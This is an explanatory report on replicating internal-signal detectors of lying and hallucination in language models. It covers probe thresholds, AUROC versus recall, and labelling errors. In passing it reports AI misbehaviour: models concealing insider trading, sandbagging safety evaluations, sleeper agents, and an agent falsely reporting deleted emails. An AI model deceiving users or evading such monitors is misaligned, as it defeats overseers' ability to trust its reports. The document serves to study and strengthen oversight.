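# Do reported gains from novel internal-signal detectors survive independent replication?

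## What these detectors measure and what counts as a replication

A language model computes a very large quantity of internal numbers as it produces text. Internal-signal detectors, also called white-box detectors, use those numbers, rather than the text alone, to flag when a model is lying, making up facts (hallucinating) or pursuing something harmful. A lie can read just like an honest answer, but the computation behind them may differ, and a tool that detected the difference would help people audit and monitor models.

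Papers that introduce such a detector usually report that it beats earlier ones. Whether other teams still find that gain depends a good deal on what the first team measured and what kind of test the later teams run.

### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which changes it a little. The vectors at each layer are the model's activations. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model often used in lie-detection research, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, so a 200-token answer produces about 131 million numbers.

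The standard tool for making sense of them is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a label such as "lie" or "honest" from activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give its linear form, which for a yes-or-no label comes down to one line:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector for one token at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For example, if h is (2, −1, 0.5) and w is (1, 0.5, −2), the products are 2, −0.5 and −1, which sum to 0.5. If b is 0.5, the score is 1.

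Training a probe means finding w and b from labelled examples. The simplest method subtracts the average activation vector over the honest answers from the average over the lies and uses the difference as w. Logistic regression instead adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. Either way, the probe is specific to one model. Activations are arranged differently in other models, so a tester who moves to a new model normally reuses the method and trains a new probe.

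Each token in an answer gets its own score, so the tester needs a way to turn many scores into a single yes or no. The Apollo probe, named after Apollo Research, uses a common method. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes it. The tester starts with statements of fact, some preceded by an instruction to be honest and others by an instruction to deceive, then cuts the last five words off each statement and trains the probe on the last five tokens that remain. To judge a new answer, the tester averages the probe's scores across all the answer's tokens and flags the answer if the mean exceeds a threshold. The tester sets that threshold at the value that only 1% of ordinary, harmless answers exceed.

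Other designs differ at nearly every step. With Did-You-Lie, Cooney and colleagues' own probe, the tester asks the model afterwards whether it lied and scores the activations at the single token where it answers yes or no, with no averaging.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations. As Barez and colleagues point out, it does not show that the model uses that information, and the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the label. The first caveat matters little for detection, because a detector that flags the right cases is useful whether or not the model uses the information. The second matters a lot, because whatever correlated with lying in the test data may be absent elsewhere.

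### Ten scores, three results

Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten answers, five of them lies. The numbers are made up.

| Answers | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five lies | 9, 8, 6, 5, 3 |
| Five honest answers | 7, 4, 2, 1, 0 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The five lies and five honest answers here form 25 pairs. The lies at 9 and 8 each outscore all five honest answers, those at 6 and 5 each outscore four, and the lie at 3 outscores three. The lie therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for chance.

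Balanced accuracy does need a threshold. With the threshold at 4.5, the alarm catches four of five lies and correctly passes four of five honest answers. Balanced accuracy is the mean of those two shares, 0.80, and chance is again 0.5.

Recall at 1% false alarms is the share of lies caught when the threshold wrongly flags at most 1% of honest answers. With five honest answers, one false alarm is a 20% rate, so there can be none and the threshold must be above 7. Two of the five lies score above it, so recall is 0.40.

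The same detector, on the same answers, scores 0.84, 0.80 or 0.40, depending on the measure. The 0.40, which is recall at a strict threshold, is the most sensitive to a change in a single answer's score. If the honest answer that scored 7 had scored 3.5 instead, recall would have doubled to 0.80, while AUROC would have risen from 0.84 to 0.92. Recall at a strict threshold depends on the few harmless answers with the highest scores, and a tester needs at least a hundred harmless answers for 1% of them to be even one answer.

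Balanced accuracy can also fall while AUROC stays the same. If we add 10 to all ten scores and leave the threshold at 4.5, AUROC stays at 0.84 because the order has not changed, but every answer now triggers the alarm and balanced accuracy drops to 0.5. Something similar happened when Cooney and colleagues tried the Apollo probe on models trained to lie. Its median AUROC was 0.75, but its median balanced accuracy was 0.52. The lies still tended to score higher than the honest answers, but the threshold was in the wrong place to separate them.

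### Working and winning

A paper about a new detector normally makes an absolute claim, that the detector performs well enough for some purpose, and a claim of gain, that it performs better than the alternative. Readers tend to conflate the two, but one can be true when the other is false.

Cooney and colleagues supply a real case of each coming without the other. They tested three detectors that do not rely on the text alone: the Apollo probe, their own Did-You-Lie probe, and a classifier called Unrelated Questions, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" on 50 irrelevant follow-up questions. The first test used models under instructions to lie. The second used model organisms, meaning models that researchers deliberately train to show a behaviour, in this case hiding something, such as a fixed belief about the user's gender. These are the median balanced accuracies:

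| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

In the middle column, all three detectors work reasonably well, and the new probe is slightly behind the others. In the right-hand column, it leads by 0.13, which would be a notable gain in most papers, but it still gets about a third of the cases wrong. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they think a weak signal could still help in an audit alongside other tools.

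The gain also depends on which alternative the detector is compared with. A second language model that read the written reasoning of the models trained to lie scored 0.82, well ahead of every detector in the table. The comparison somewhat favors the second model, because the team had kept only lies where the hidden belief was visible in the written reasoning, but it is still relevant to someone deciding what to install.

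### Rerunning, rebuilding and testing elsewhere

"Replication" covers several activities that fail for different reasons. One is reproduction, which means running the original code on the original data. If the result differs from the published number, something is wrong with the record, such as a missing file, a changed software version, an unreported setting, or an error in copying the table, but the detector might still be fine. If the result matches, the published number could still be wrong, because rerunning the code repeats any mistake in the code or the labels.

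Reimplementation means rebuilding the method from its description and testing it on the original data. A failure here is harder to interpret, because the description may omit something that affects the score, or the second team may have made an error. Cooney and colleagues seem to have had the first problem with the Apollo probe. They could match its reported performance only after copying a step in the released code that departed from the written method. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers on scientific rigour in machine learning and found little work of this kind. The notable exception was an earlier attempt by Raff to reimplement 255 papers.

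A re-test applies the method to new data, labels or models that the original claim should cover. If the method fails, the claim holds less broadly than it seemed to. The first test may have overstated the method's performance, or the method may have a limit that nobody had found yet. Whether a result counts as a failure depends on the original claim. A probe that catches lies told on instruction but misses lies instilled by training has failed if it was claimed to detect lies, but not if it was claimed to detect only lies told on instruction.

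Researchers define replication terms differently. Raff and colleagues call rebuilding a method on the original data a form of "replicability". *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) calls it "independent reproducibility", and *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), from a NeurIPS programme, calls it a check of robustness. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) reserves "replication" for tests on independent data, which is closest to what this report calls a re-test. It also notes that passing one of these checks does not imply passing another.

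### What "independent" asks for

A replication needs more than different authors to count as independent. Boulesteix and Eugster (2012), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, set three conditions for a neutral comparison. Its main purpose must be to compare methods, not to introduce a new one. Its authors must be reasonably neutral, which someone who published one of the methods six months earlier probably is not. They must also choose the data, methods and criteria on rational grounds.

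In their account, this matters mainly because researchers favor their own methods, usually without dishonesty. If a technical problem makes a rival's method run slightly badly, researchers tend to accept the poor result, but they would search stubbornly for the bug if it affected their own method. They also know how to set their own method's parameters and may guess at the others'. They pick data on which the new idea looks good, and they refine the idea on the same data they later use to test it. Two of the larger hazards are researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices a team can make after seeing results, and adaptive overfitting, which inflates scores when earlier results on a test set guide later choices.

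An audit in another area of machine learning suggests how large the effect can be. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined methods derived from SMOTE, a 2002 technique that creates synthetic examples of a rare class. In the papers that introduced them, the new methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. When the audit tested ten methods of this family under a single protocol, no variant beat SMOTE on AUROC with a strong classifier.

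Partisanship may not explain all of that. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) tested pairs of biostatistics methods built for the same job, each on the study design used in the other's paper. Three of the four methods did worse on the other's design, mainly because the data sets were different. Four methods is a tiny sample, but the result fits a more innocent explanation, that people build a method for the kind of data they know, test it on that kind of data, and are right about how well it works there.

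Many re-evaluations of detectors come from teams proposing a rival, so they fail the first of Boulesteix and Eugster's conditions. In *Did you lie?*, for example, the same team built the Did-You-Lie probe, wrote the tests and ran the competitors. Its findings may still be right. The team tuned the detectors' settings on a common validation set where that applied, and reported the results in which its own probe trails. Boulesteix and Eugster also point out that a team proposing a new method has no particular stake in how two older methods compare, so that part of the table is free of the main bias. Both older methods may score too low, though, because they may have received less care than the new one.

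### The replication crisis as background

Concern about whether published results replicate comes in large part from the social sciences, where large replication projects over the past decade or so have confirmed only about half of the findings they tested. The broadest evidence comes from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, each tested on data not used in the original study. It excludes 27 further attempts that mixed new data with old, because they were not independent of the original result.

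The replications found a statistically significant result in the same direction, the usual criterion for success, for 49.3% of the papers. The median effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10 on a correlation scale (r), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The new studies were large enough to have a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

Other parts of SCORE ran checks closer to reproduction. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that researchers who repeated the original analysis on the original data got the published result at least approximately for 74% of 143 papers, and precisely for 54%. These figures were 91% and 77% for papers that had shared both data and code, and 38% and 11% where the researchers had to rebuild the data set from public sources.

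The 49.3% figure depends on how replication is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria of success, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A hypothetical study with roughly SCORE's median figures shows how the same result can pass one criterion and fail another. The original study has 206 participants and a correlation of r = 0.25, while the replication has 545 participants and r = 0.10. The replication result is significant and in the same direction as the original, so it counts as a success on the usual criterion. But its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with its data, runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. This excludes the original 0.25, so the replication fails on the criterion that produced the 28.6% figure.

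If the repeat finds r = 0.05, the effect is too weak to distinguish from zero with 545 people, but the combined effect from pooling the two studies is still comfortably significant. This pooling criterion produced the 74.8% figure. It is generous because SCORE selected only positive results and each original study counts towards its own confirmation. Some of the spread between criteria arises because most of them could be applied to only some of the papers, in one case about two thirds.

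Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, argues that offering such a range of criteria is misguided. On this view, a replication should test whether the original claim can be made again by the original rule, and whether the effect is of similar size; the other criteria address different questions. The same advice applies to detectors. If the original paper reported recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, a good AUROC does not show that the result replicated. If it reported a gain, the second team also has to run the method that the gain was measured against.

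These failure rates do not carry over to detectors, so half of these papers failing does not mean that half of all detectors will. One reason is that the cost of replication differs between fields. Raff and colleagues note that in medicine or the social sciences, a full replication is the least costly way to check a result. In machine learning, code and data are often public, and a rerun needs computing time instead of new participants. Replication is also getting cheaper. For the SMOTE audit, AI agents carried out five reimplementations under the authors' written rules. Lower costs give researchers less excuse for leaving results unchecked, but also more chances to catch errors early.

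The detectors' effects are also much larger. For two groups of equal size with bell-shaped scores, r = 0.25 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64, and r = 0.10 to about 0.56. By contrast, Barez and colleagues describe a probe that detected triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99 in "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Sampling luck does not produce an AUROC that high, so if such a result fails to hold up, the likelier causes are wrong labels, a giveaway in the test data, or a model organism unlike anything that arises naturally. A replication that follows the same procedure will miss all of these. Tyner and colleagues warn that in their own field, too, an original study and its replication can agree because they share a flawed measure.

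When Cooney and colleagues changed only the wording of the question behind their probe, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.79, though on some models the new wording scored higher. Many published gains are not much larger than that difference, and they may well shrink on replication, as small effects have in the social sciences.

The models that detectors are tested on also keep changing. Replicators in political science face a mild form of this problem. Tyner and colleagues note that someone repeating a 2009 experiment that used President Obama as its example has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president. Detector researchers face the problem with every new generation of models. Across 31 models, Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their detectors, including the judge of written reasoning, were better at catching lies told on instruction when the model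 was more capable, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. A re-test on a newer model can therefore succeed even if the original detector was mediocre, because the newer model is easier to probe. A re-test can also fail on a new model without casting doubt on the score the first team measured on the old one.

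## Rerunning the published method and its alarm threshold

The simplest way to check a published detector is to rebuild it and see whether it reproduces the reported result. At least two teams have done this with the Apollo probe, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three co-authors introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). One team found that the result depended on how the alarm threshold was set. The probe missed far more lies when they set the threshold as the paper describes than when they followed the released code.

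### The probe as published

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the probe for Llama 3.3 70B. In their main training set, Instructed-Pairs, the model's reply is the same statement of fact under both an honest and a deceptive instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the honest instruction as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The other instruction asks for a deceptive person. Because the replies match, the probe can tell the two cases apart only by the instruction's effect on the activations. Each statement is cut short, for example at "The blue whale is the", before the model commits to "largest" or "smallest". Otherwise the probe might learn to recognise true statements rather than an intention to deceive.

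The original team also trained a version of the probe on roleplaying scenarios. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) test it as a separate probe, but the two rebuilds discussed here both use the contrasting instructions. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the original team also compared logistic regression, the difference between average activations, and probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many). Logistic regression was the best at separating deceptive replies from unrelated conversations.

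The tests were very different from training examples such as facts about whales. In one, the model concealed insider trading. In another, it sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. In the Roleplaying dataset, it played a deceptive character. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across their tests, and Cooney and colleagues give the original recall as at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate. Those results are very good for a probe whose training examples included no trading or evaluations.

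According to Cooney and colleagues, the original paper also warned that the threshold was highly unstable in practice, and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could change recall a great deal. AUROC may barely reflect this. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind with different settings, then repeated the exercise on Llama 3.3 70B, where the choice of layer accounted for only 5.8% of the variation in AUROC. The wording of the instructions dominated that variation, so the layer's small share doesn't prove that its effect is small. Still, a team that compared layers by AUROC alone could easily miss a large change in recall.

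Cooney and colleagues describe training the probe on the last five tokens that remain after the cut, while Natarajan and colleagues describe training nominally the same probe on every token except the final five. In the same experiment, the choice of tokens accounted for 0.3% of the variation on Llama 3.3 70B, so this mismatch probably matters little for ranking, but the difference in threshold did matter.

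### Tokens in place of replies

Under the written method, the tester averages the token scores within each harmless reply before setting the 1% threshold. The harmless replies come from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and answers.

Cooney and colleagues found that the released code skips the averaging at this stage. It pools the token scores from all the harmless replies and sets the threshold at their 99th percentile, the score that 1% of individual tokens exceed. The probe still scores each new reply by its average, so the code compares an average with a threshold set on individual tokens.

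Cooney and colleagues reproduced the published performance with the pooled threshold, but recall on the Roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2% when they used the threshold described in the paper. About 23 of every 100 deceptive replies scored between the two thresholds, so the probe caught them only with the pooled one. Someone who only reran the released code would have got 96% again and reported a successful reproduction.

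The error runs in an unexpected direction. Single tokens vary more than averages do, so the top 1% of tokens will usually start at a higher score than the top 1% of replies. A threshold set on tokens should therefore be too strict, and the published recall should have been too low. Cooney and colleagues remark that one might not expect the difference to matter much. But pooling can also set the threshold too low, and a made-up example shows one way this can happen.

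Suppose the tester has 100 harmless replies. Of these, 98 are 200 tokens long, and in each one half the tokens score 0 and half score 2, for an average of 1. The other two replies are only ten tokens long. Every token scores 5 in one of them and 6 in the other.

The pool holds 19,620 tokens, so its top 1% is about 196 tokens. The two short replies supply only 20 of those and the rest score 2, so the pooled threshold is 2. But the two short replies are 2% of all replies, so to hold false alarms to one reply in 100, the tester has to raise the threshold to 5, which only the reply averaging 6 exceeds. The example also includes five lies, with average scores of 8, 7, 4, 3 and 1.5.

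| | Tokens pooled | Replies averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Lies caught | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Pooling doubles both the share of lies caught and the false alarms, but the label still reads "1%". Removing the two short replies reverses the error. The pooled threshold stays at 2, but all the remaining replies average 1, so the correct threshold drops to 1 and pooling now misses the lie at 1.5. Cooney and colleagues do not explain why the pooled threshold was too low for the real probe. Short replies with high scores are one possible cause, but nobody has shown this.

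### How much of the original claim is left

The error doesn't change the probe's weights or AUROCs, so it doesn't affect a tester who ranks replies by suspicion score and reads the top of the list. But it undermines the claim about alarms, which matters more to someone who wants to run the probe continuously and act when it raises an alarm.

The probe probably did catch 96% of the deceptive replies, but at a false-alarm rate above 1%, because a threshold that is too low flags extra harmless replies along with the extra lies. Cooney and colleagues don't give that rate. They give a corrected figure only for Roleplaying, so the size of the correction for insider trading or sandbagging is unknown. It could be much smaller there if the deceptive replies score far above both thresholds.

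A mismatch of this kind is more serious when a paper claims a gain. If one team measures its own detector with a pooled threshold and a rival's with a threshold set per reply, the difference in recall could come entirely from the thresholds. A spurious gap of 23 points would be larger than most of the gains papers report for new detectors.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Cooney and colleagues thank Bilal Chughtai, one of the original authors, for discussion and feedback, which suggests that the two sides were in contact, but it is unclear whether Chughtai agrees with the correction. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) had already raised a different worry about this kind of test, that a model placed in a fictional scenario may be following an instruction to play a deceptive character without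 intending to make anyone believe something false. This is a problem with the labels, so changing the threshold can't fix it.

### A rebuild that got a third number

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) also rebuilt the probe in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Before studying Chinese models that censor political topics, they checked their code against the original result. They trained the probe on Instructed-Pairs, using activations after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B, and set the threshold with 1,000 Alpaca replies. On Roleplaying, they got an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

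Casademunt and colleagues report that their result matches the original, which is hard to reconcile with the original recall of 96% on Roleplaying that Cooney and colleagues give. The two teams may have compared their results with different figures in the original paper. Casademunt and colleagues also do not state whether they set the threshold on tokens or on replies, so their result can't show which calculation produced the published number. If 86.7% is the right baseline, the correction lowers recall by about 14 points instead of 23, which is still a large loss.

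The ranking has held up in an independent rebuild, but recall still differs between sources, which report that nominally the same probe catches 96%, 87% or 73% of the deceptive replies in this dataset. The instability warned about in the original paper may be part of the reason. A 1% threshold set on 1,000 harmless replies depends on the ten highest-scoring ones, and small differences in training could easily change which ten those are.

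The phrase "1% false alarms" can also mislead, even when the tester calculates the threshold correctly. The 1% refers to Alpaca replies, which are ordinary answers to ordinary requests, whereas AUROC normally compares deceptive replies with honest replies from the same scenario. An honest reply in a tense roleplay may score much higher than a recipe, so the threshold may flag more than 1% of honest replies in that scenario.

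Casademunt and colleagues' results for a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, show that a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate can flag a much larger share of honest replies. They trained a new probe for that model, and at the 1% setting it caught 90.1% of the deceptive Roleplaying replies, but its AUROC was only 0.817. If the probe had flagged just 1% of the honest Roleplaying replies, its AUROC would have been at least 0.901 × 0.99, or about 0.89, because every deceptive reply above the threshold outscores every honest reply below it. An AUROC of 0.817 means that the probe flagged at least 9% of the honest replies, assuming that both figures come from the same set of scores. An operator monitoring roleplay conversations would then see at least nine times as many false alarms as the 1% setting implies.

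Natarajan and colleagues also note that the original probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies. Someone who rebuilds the probe exactly as described can still get too many false alarms in the conversations it is meant to monitor. The tester can fix this by setting the threshold on harmless replies from the setting where the alarm will run, if those replies are available.

### Strong ranking, weak alarm

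Neither a correctly set threshold nor a high AUROC guarantees a useful alarm. The clearest recent example comes from a different detector. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 477 simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and added obstacles or competing demands. A judge model then compared each agent's report with the record of the agent's actions. One agent used up its search quota, deleted nothing, and told the user that all the eligible email threads were gone.

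To test whether probes could catch such reports, the team replayed the finished transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained logistic-regression probes on its activations at layer 27. They scored each transcript by the highest-scoring token the agent wrote, whereas the Apollo probe would have used the average. The probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 real transcripts from Gemini agents, 37 of which contained such claims, but its recall depended heavily on the threshold.

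| False alarms per harmless turn | Transcripts with false claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

An AUROC near 0.98 is compatible with such a weak alarm. Suppose six of the 295 honest transcripts score above all 37 false ones, and the other 289 score below all of them. The AUROC is then 289/295, or about 0.98. But a 1% limit allows only two false alarms among 295 honest transcripts, so the threshold has to be above at least four of those six. That puts it above every false transcript as well, which makes recall zero.

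The real figures are rough because there are only 37 positives. One transcript changes recall by 2.7 percentage points, and the 18.9% is compatible with a true recall from about 9% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues count recall per transcript but false alarms per turn. Their transcripts average 16 turns, so an honest transcript has several chances to set off the alarm, and more than 1% of honest transcripts may do so. Even with those allowances, the alarm is far worse than a reader would expect from the AUROC of 0.979 alone. When the team widened the target to include concealment and evasive wording, AUROC fell to 0.943 and recall at 2% false alarms fell to 35.9%.

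*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a milder case. The study tested a monitor that combines activations with information observable from outside the model, and it set a minimum recall of 80% in advance. On one test set, MUP, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the positive cases at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, and 74% at a 10% limit. On another, LASR, its AUROC was 0.935 and its recall was 72% and 78% at the same limits. A looser LASR threshold, using activations alone, reached 81% recall but flagged 11.4% of the harmless cases, exceeding the 10% limit. The pooled threshold seems to have raised the Apollo probe's recall in the same way, by allowing more false alarms.

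More harmless data would not have fixed the LASR alarm. The study attributes the near miss at 10% partly to having too few harmless cases to set the threshold precisely, but the failure at 5% mainly to overlap between the highest-scoring harmless cases and the positive ones. Using more of the data to set the threshold did not help. A tester can correct a badly placed threshold afterwards, but fixing overlapping scores requires a better detector.

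The threshold also changed how much the activations seemed to add. On MUP, including them raised recall by 26 percentage points at the 5% false-alarm limit, with a 95% interval from 15 to 43. At the 10% limit they added about 8 points, with an interval from −2 to 22, so the true gain might be zero. Two teams could run this monitor on the same data, choose different but reasonable limits, and disagree about whether the activations were worth including.

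## Checking that the labels are right

Every score in a detector paper measures how well the detector's output matches labels that someone assigned to mark answers as lies or hallucinations. If the labels are wrong, a tester can rerun the code and set the threshold correctly but still get a misleading score. Random labelling errors lower a detector's score, while errors that correlate with the signal it reads can raise it.

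### How two wrong labels change a score

In the earlier made-up example, the five lies scored 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, the five honest answers scored 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the AUROC was 0.84. If the labeller mistakenly marked one random lie as honest and one random honest answer as a lie, the AUROC would average 0.70 over the 25 possible combinations.

But suppose the labeller distrusts long answers, and the detector also tends to give long answers high scores. The labeller is then most likely to mislabel a long honest answer, such as the one that scored 7, and a short lie, such as the one that scored 3. The answers labelled as lies now score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and those labelled as honest score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0, although the detector and the number of wrong labels haven't changed.

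*Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019), which builds on a derivation in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), gives a general formula for the random case. Rewritten for AUROC, it is:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here a is the share of answers labelled as lies that really are lies, and b is the share of answers labelled as honest that are really lies. In the example a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.34, or 0.70. The factor of 0.6 applies to every detector, so random errors don't favor any of them, but they shrink the gaps between them. A true gain of 0.05 would appear as 0.03, which noise could easily hide.

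Researchers differ on whether to call this shrinkage towards 0.5 a bias. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, call AUROC "unbiased" under independent errors, while *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) counts the shrinkage as a bias. Both papers agree that errors correlated with the detector's score are worse, because they can change which method wins.

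### When long answers count as hallucinations

That has happened in research on hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) re-evaluated six detectors on questions with short factual answers. Papers in this area often label answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap originally developed for judging summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, even if other words come between them. The score is twice the length of that sequence, divided by the total number of words in both answers. An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination.

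In one of the team's examples, a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written gave a correct 12-word sentence ending in "1813". The reference answer is just "1813", so the sentence scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, any correct answer of six words or more fails. Another model answer gave "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.5 and passes.

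Janiak and colleagues compared these labels with those of a model judge, GPT-4o mini, which saw the question, the reference and the answer and decided whether the answer was correct. They used two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and three question sets: NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. These are the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt:

| Method | What it reads | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
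|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | Activations | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | Activations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | Activations | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Perplexity | Output probabilities | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Output probabilities | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | Output probabilities | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Answer length | Text | 0.934 | 0.634 |

The first three are internal-signal detectors, which use different measures of how widely the activations spread. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. The two entropy methods measure uncertainty across several sampled answers, and semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing.

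EigenScore beats semantic entropy by 0.037 with ROUGE labels but trails it by 0.060 with judge labels. The averages over all three question sets show the same reversal for both models, so whether reading the activations seems to help depends on the choice of labels. On Llama, switching from ROUGE to judge labels raised the averages for all three probability-based methods at least slightly and lowered them for all three internal methods.

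The paper's headline figure is a performance drop of up to 45.9%, for perplexity in this table. That figure divides the loss of 0.268 by the lower score, 0.584, but as a share of the original 0.852, the loss is about 31%. The paper doesn't always divide by the same score, so the same average fall for eRank on Llama appears as 20.2% in one comparison and 16.7% in another. Neither percentage is ideal, because an AUROC of 0.5 is already no better than chance. Perplexity's apparent lead over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

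### Length as a rival detector

Answer length is the best detector in the ROUGE column, and measuring it requires no access to the model. ROUGE marks down long answers, and Janiak and colleagues found that EigenScore also correlates strongly with length (0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral). As with the distrustful labeller in the example above, a long correct answer gets a high suspicion score and ROUGE labels it wrong, so the evaluation counts it as a successful detection.

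Two further experiments support that explanation. When the team repeated the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers without adding any facts, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964. When they put five short example answers in the prompt, the models tended to answer in the format of the references, and much of the discrepancy disappeared. EigenScore's average on Llama then fell only from 0.761 to 0.747, so a paper that had tested it with example answers would have had little to correct.

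Length remains a decent detector even with the judge's labels, because wrong answers do tend to be longer. With examples in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, ahead of EigenScore's 0.694. On Llama it reached 0.721, behind EigenScore's 0.747. The activations therefore add little, if anything, beyond length in these tests.

eRank deserves a separate mention because Janiak and colleagues adapted it as a hallucination detector themselves. By the usual labels they had a new internal method with an AUROC of 0.925, comfortably ahead of all five existing detectors in the table. They reported it as a negative result. Another team, using the customary labels in good faith, could easily have published it as an advance.

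### Who checks the judge?

The case against ROUGE depends on the judge being better, and the evidence for that is a study of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. Three volunteers, recruited among friends and acquaintances, labelled each answer, and they agreed well with one another. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| | ROUGE | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 70 | 67 | 67 |
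| Correct answers flagged, of 130 | 100 | 24 |
| Answers labelled as the humans did | 97 of 200 | 173 of 200 |

Janiak and colleagues deliberately picked answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. An appendix implies that all 200 answers were of this kind, but that can't be right. Each method caught 67 of the same 70 wrong answers, so the two must have agreed on at least 64 of them. The sample still contains far more disputed answers than a random one would, which makes ROUGE's flags look less reliable than they usually are.

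ROUGE does over-flag, however. Over all of NQ-Open, it accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers, while the judge accepted 39.0%. ROUGE must therefore have rejected at least four in five of the answers the judge accepted, which is close to the 100 in 130 from the human study.

Santilli and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with a broader check. They compared seven ways of labelling answers across four models, four data sets and eight detection methods, and had four people label each of 450 answers. Model judges agreed best with the human labels. Changing the labels changed the ranking of the detectors, including probes. Answer length was competitive under the word-overlap labels but ranked last under the model judges.

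Santilli and colleagues also warn that a judge can bring back the problem it is meant to solve. If the same language model both labels the answers and forms part of the detector, the labels and the detector will probably be wrong on the same answers. A shared sensitivity to writing style would have the same effect and be harder to spot than a shared sensitivity to length.

Even an accurate judge can produce misleading labels if it is given the wrong criteria. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, and these refusals made up more than a quarter of the answers labeled as hallucinations. A detector could do well on such data by detecting refusals, which are already obvious from the text.

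Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* by re-evaluating 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more than confident errors. But the model's internal signals were more informative than its output for errors that persisted however the team reworded the question. Mixed labels can therefore also hide a strength of internal-signal detectors, because they combine the cases where those detectors help with easier ones.

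### A false statement is not yet a lie

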